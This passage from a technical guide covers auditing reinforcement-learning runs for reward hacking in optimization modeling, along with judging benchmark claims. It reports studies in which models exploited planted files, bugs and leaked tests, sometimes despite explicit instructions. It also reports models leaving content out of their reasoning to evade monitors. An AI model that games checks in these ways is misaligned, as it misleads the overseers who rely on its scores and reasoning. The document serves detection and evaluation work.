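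On CodeContests, NOPO reduced the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 20.7% to 16.6%, while GRPO increased it. But when the model had only one attempt, it solved 37.2% of the problems with GRPO, compared with 26.9% with NOPO and 25.0% without training. NOPO is therefore better suited to systems that can generate many answers and choose among them than to systems that return the first one.

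The method also needs a check that finds most failures. On a set of olympiad problems, the verifier was a language model that flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong answers. On these problems, NOPO beat GRPO by 0.9 points with the smaller model and lost by 0.5 points with the larger one.

A solver reward fits this approach only if its labels are right and its tolerance is not too strict. If the label for the tire problem were 25, NOPO would penalize the correct formulation. Even with the right label, NOPO would never penalize the formulation that omits the budget.

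Ignoring accepted responses also does not stop them from becoming more likely. In the earlier example with three responses, reducing the probability of the rejected one raises the scores of the other two in proportion to their current probabilities, just as ordinary reward does. From the same starting point, NOPO would therefore follow the same path at a different speed, and correct responses would again eventually become rarer. The improvement that Xu and colleagues measured must come from features of real training that the example omits, such as small groups of varied responses and the different weight given to each prompt.

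## Auditing a run and judging its reported gains

Tests before training cover only the wrong responses that designers thought of. During training the policy produces others, and the training record, including the reward, is not enough to identify them reliably, so someone has to judge a sample of accepted responses independently.

### Sampling accepted responses

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of a policy's responses, and an audit of 200 accepted responses, chosen at random, finds 30 wrong ones. The estimated hacked share is 15%, and the share of all responses that are both accepted and correct is

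```
0.90 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.765
```

This 76.5% is the figure to track during training, alongside the reward and the hacked share. If it falls while the reward rises, the model has started reward hacking.

A sample of 200 leaves considerable uncertainty. With 30 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the hacked share runs from about 10% to 21%, so the share of all responses that are both accepted and correct could be between 71% and 81%.

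If none of 300 audited responses is wrong, the hacked share is below about 1% with 95% confidence. A policy with a hacked share of 1% would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing such an audit. In general, finding no errors among n responses gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the hacked share, at the same confidence level. In a run with eight million accepted responses, a 1% share would still mean 80,000 rewarded errors.

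Detecting growth in the hacked share takes larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, an auditor needs about 430 responses from each of the two checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) being compared.

This arithmetic holds only if the responses are independent, but responses to the same prompt often share a mistake. If the 300 responses came from only 40 prompts, and responses to the same prompt were either all right or all wrong, an audit that found no errors would show only that the hacked share was below about 7%. Auditors should therefore draw responses from as many prompts as possible.

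Auditors may also want to sample extra responses to hard problems, where errors are more likely, but they must then weight each group's error rate by its share of accepted responses. If 80% of accepted responses answer easy problems, and auditors find 2 errors among 100 of those and 30 among 100 answers to hard problems, the hacked share is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. Without weighting, the 32 errors in 200 responses would give 16%.

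A smaller sample of rejected responses shows how often the verifier rejects correct ones. It can also expose wrong labels, for example when most rejected responses to a problem give the same value and the auditor finds that it is correct.

Each audit describes only the policy that produced the sample. In the train-puzzle experiment by Helff and colleagues, the score for all accepted answers and the score for real rules diverged only after about 250 steps, so an audit at step 200 would have given little warning. Repairing the verifier, or using audit results to correct the update, also changes which errors training favors. Designers therefore need to audit new samples at regular intervals, after any sharp change in the reward, and when they have the final model.

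### Who can judge a formulation

An auditor can start with the plan the solver returns. In the tire problem, a plan with 13 planes and 13 trucks is visibly over budget. *OptiMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in which a plan stored more inventory than the company had room for. After seeing the plan, the language model found a reversed inequality.

A sensible plan doesn't prove that the formulation is right, so the auditor also has to find the code that matches each sentence of the problem text.

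Experts in operations research are the best judges, but their time is expensive. For OptiMind, a team of faculty members and doctoral students reviewed three test sets, about 500 problems in total, four times over a month. They also noticed that models repeat the same mistakes on problems of the same type, such as swapping inflows and outflows in network problems. Auditors could also use the resulting library of about 200 hints, sorted by problem type, as a checklist.

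Automatic checks can reduce the experts' work. If a reference formulation exists, a program can solve both it and the model's formulation with changed data and flag disagreements. The experts then read the flagged responses and a random sample of the others, since the program may have missed some errors.

A language model can also do this screening, but designers have to measure how well it works. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 Nano, a small general model, on three sets of programs. It scored a correct program above an incorrect one only 60% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models probably do better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) checked its automatic cheating monitor against cases that people had identified by hand, and still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

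If an auditor's error rates are known, a designer can correct for them:

```
hacked share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)
```

If an auditor flags 15% of the sample, detects 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct responses, the estimated hacked share is (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 13%. If the auditor detected only 50% of errors, the estimate would be 22%. Designers can measure the detection and false-flag rates by mixing formulations with known verdicts into the sample.

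### Warning signs between audits

Audits take too long to repeat at every step, so designers also need signals that a program can compute. The most informative is usually the gap between the training verifier's scores and those of a stricter verifier that has no influence on training. Both score the same responses to held-out problems. For the tire problem, the training verifier could compare a single value, while the stricter one also solves the formulation with changed data.

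A widening gap between the two verifiers' scores suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the difference between them, as in the train-puzzle experiment. The gap can also widen because the policy has started to write unusual but correct responses that the stricter verifier rejects. A constant gap is less worrying. In Zhang's MBPP experiment, the weak tests inflated the reward by about 8 points without detectable harm. If both verifiers rely on a reference that omits the budget, neither can detect the omission. Designers who choose the final checkpoint by its score on the stricter verifier need another check for the result they report, because their choice may favor a checkpoint that benefits from that verifier's flaws.

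A sudden jump in reward can indicate an exploit that works on many problems at once, so the CUDA-L1 team inspected the code whenever one occurred. But reward can also jump when a policy learns to use the required tags. Guan and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by plotting the format and answer rewards separately. Omitting constraints would probably not cause a jump, because each omission earns the reward only on some problems.

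Code that becomes shorter or more uniform can be another sign of exploitation, because a program that prints a stored answer needs only a few lines, and a trick that works on many problems makes programs look alike. In the OMSO run, the reasoning became longer as accuracy rose, while the code stayed about the same length. Guan and colleagues conclude that changes in program length cannot explain the improvement. But leaving out the budget constraint removes only one line, which hardly affects the average length. More specific counts are more useful, such as the share of programs that call the solver or the number of constraints in the exported model. If the number of constraints drops for the same set of problems, an audit is worthwhile, although the policy may have found more compact formulations.

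Designers can also read the policy's reasoning. An admission there is useful evidence of an exploit, but the lack of one proves little. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but the tests do not show how often models do this without instructions.

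### Planted exploits

Designers can also plant a shortcut in the environment and let software record every use of it. Nobody then has to interpret the model's response. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, applied this idea to text games in May 2026. They gave models access to a simulated file system with up to two of four planted exploits, and tested 12 models on 21 games. Each test was a series of three games, and the rate is the share of series in which the model used the exploit at least once:

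| Planted exploit | Average rate |
|---|---|
| A bug in the game's source code | 34.8% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| A hidden file with the solution | 12.7% |
| A file that can change the opponent's instructions | 3.8% |

The average over all four was 17.2%, and individual models ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. In further experiments with five of the models, rates generally rose as the games became harder. In longer series of the word game Wordle, models often played several games before they first used the exploit, so a short test could miss the behavior. After first using it, they almost always used it again.

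In August 2026, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, extended the method to 89 programming and command-line tasks. They placed the reference solution and the tests in a folder named "admin" and logged every access. Five models attempted each task with five different prompts, and used the planted files in 359 of 2,183 completed runs, or 16.4%. The columns show what the prompt added to the task:

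| Model | No warning | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid an information leak | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

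The first column is the hardest to interpret. A notice in the folder describes the files but, in the printed version, doesn't forbid reading them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The other columns are stronger evidence because the prompt told the models to avoid shortcuts.

The log is reliable for the planted files but misses every other exploit, so the rates are lower bounds. The rates also don't predict other kinds of cheating. The researchers tested four of the models, all except Gemini, on two other benchmarks. These models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by violating the specification, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie.

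Both studies tested finished models, but designers could use the method during training if the planted shortcut earns no reward. For a solver task, they could leave a file of false labels in the sandbox. If the file gives 27 for the tire problem, a program that opens the file and returns 27 has probably copied the answer. It earns nothing because the true label is 26. If the file held true labels, training would teach the policy to read it. Even with false labels, the policy may learn to ignore this file without becoming less willing to use other shortcuts. The method also can't detect an omitted constraint.

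### Comparing benchmark scores

Many published scores for optimization modeling come from benchmarks that contain wrong answers. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found an error rate of at least 26.4% in NL4OPT. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* reports error rates of 15% to 54% across benchmarks, with IndustryOR the worst, and calls published scores "optimistic upper bounds".

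Wrong answers in a test set can also make scores too low, because correct formulations get marked as failures. This seems to have been the larger effect in the OptiMind study. Zhang and colleagues found that 50% of the problems in IndustryOR, 51% in MAMO Complex and 41% in OptMATH needed correction or clarification. The open model GPT-OSS-20B scored between 40% and 60% on the original test sets and, without any further training, between 70% and 90% on the corrected ones.

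Several groups have corrected these test sets separately, so scores under the same benchmark name may refer to different problems and answers. Chen and colleagues evaluated SIRL on 211 MAMO Complex problems. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) uses 203, which it attributes to a revision by Chen and colleagues. The percentages in the SemOPT paper are consistent with a set of 111 problems, from the collection that Xiao and colleagues cleaned in their survey. *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also uses that survey's corrected subsets, while OptiMind has its own version.

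SIRL scored 62.1% on MAMO Complex in its own paper (131 of 211 problems) and 80.2% in the SemOPT comparison (89 of 111). If the 111 problems are among the 211 and have the same answers, a single model could earn both scores by solving 42 of the other 100. In the PEARL study, the released 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.28%, which corresponds to 88 of 111. The choice of test set probably explains most of the gap between 62.1% and the two higher scores, although the released model may also differ from the one in the paper.

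SemOPT's 82.9% on this set is therefore comparable with SIRL's score of 80.2%, not SIRL's 62.1%, and the difference is 92 problems solved versus 89. OptiMind's 92.3% comes from yet another version of the test, and its model could use hints and revise its work over five turns.

Test tolerances differ as well, from one part in a million for SIRL and SemOPT to 5% for OMSO. Researchers who save the values their programs return can rescore them under any tolerance with almost no extra work.

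### Questions to ask about a reported gain

1. **Did all methods face the same test?** The problems, answers and tolerance should match. Scores copied from other papers often don't meet this condition.

2. **How many attempts did each method get, and who chose among them?** Zhou and colleagues report that SemOPT beats the strongest baseline by an average of 7.6 points on three complex test sets. That figure counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts was right, so it assumes someone who already knows the answer. When SemOPT's own reward model chooses the attempt, the average lead is 3.7 points.

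3. **What did the untrained model score under the same conditions?** The prompt, tools and number of turns can matter as much as training. A version of OptiMind trained only by imitation rose from 73.0% to 81.6% on OptMATH when it could use five turns instead of one.

4. **How many problems account for the gain?** At an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way with 100 problems and 23 points with 18, the apparent size of the ComplexOR test set in the SemOPT paper. Counting the problems that only one method solves is more informative. On 79 hard problems, SemOPT alone solved seven and SIRL alone solved one. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

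5. **Where did the training labels come from?** When Zhang and colleagues generated new answers for 2,700 training problems from OR-Instruct, 602 differed from the original labels. OMSO's training problems came from the same collection. Some differences may reflect changes to incomplete problem texts or mistakes in the new answers, but a rate of 22% calls for a check. Readers should also ask whether any test problems were in the training data.

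6. **Did anyone audit accepted answers before and after training?** If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, but the share of wrong formulations among the matches rises from 5% to 20%, the share of correct answers has grown only from 57% to 60%. Twelve of the 15 points are then accepted errors.
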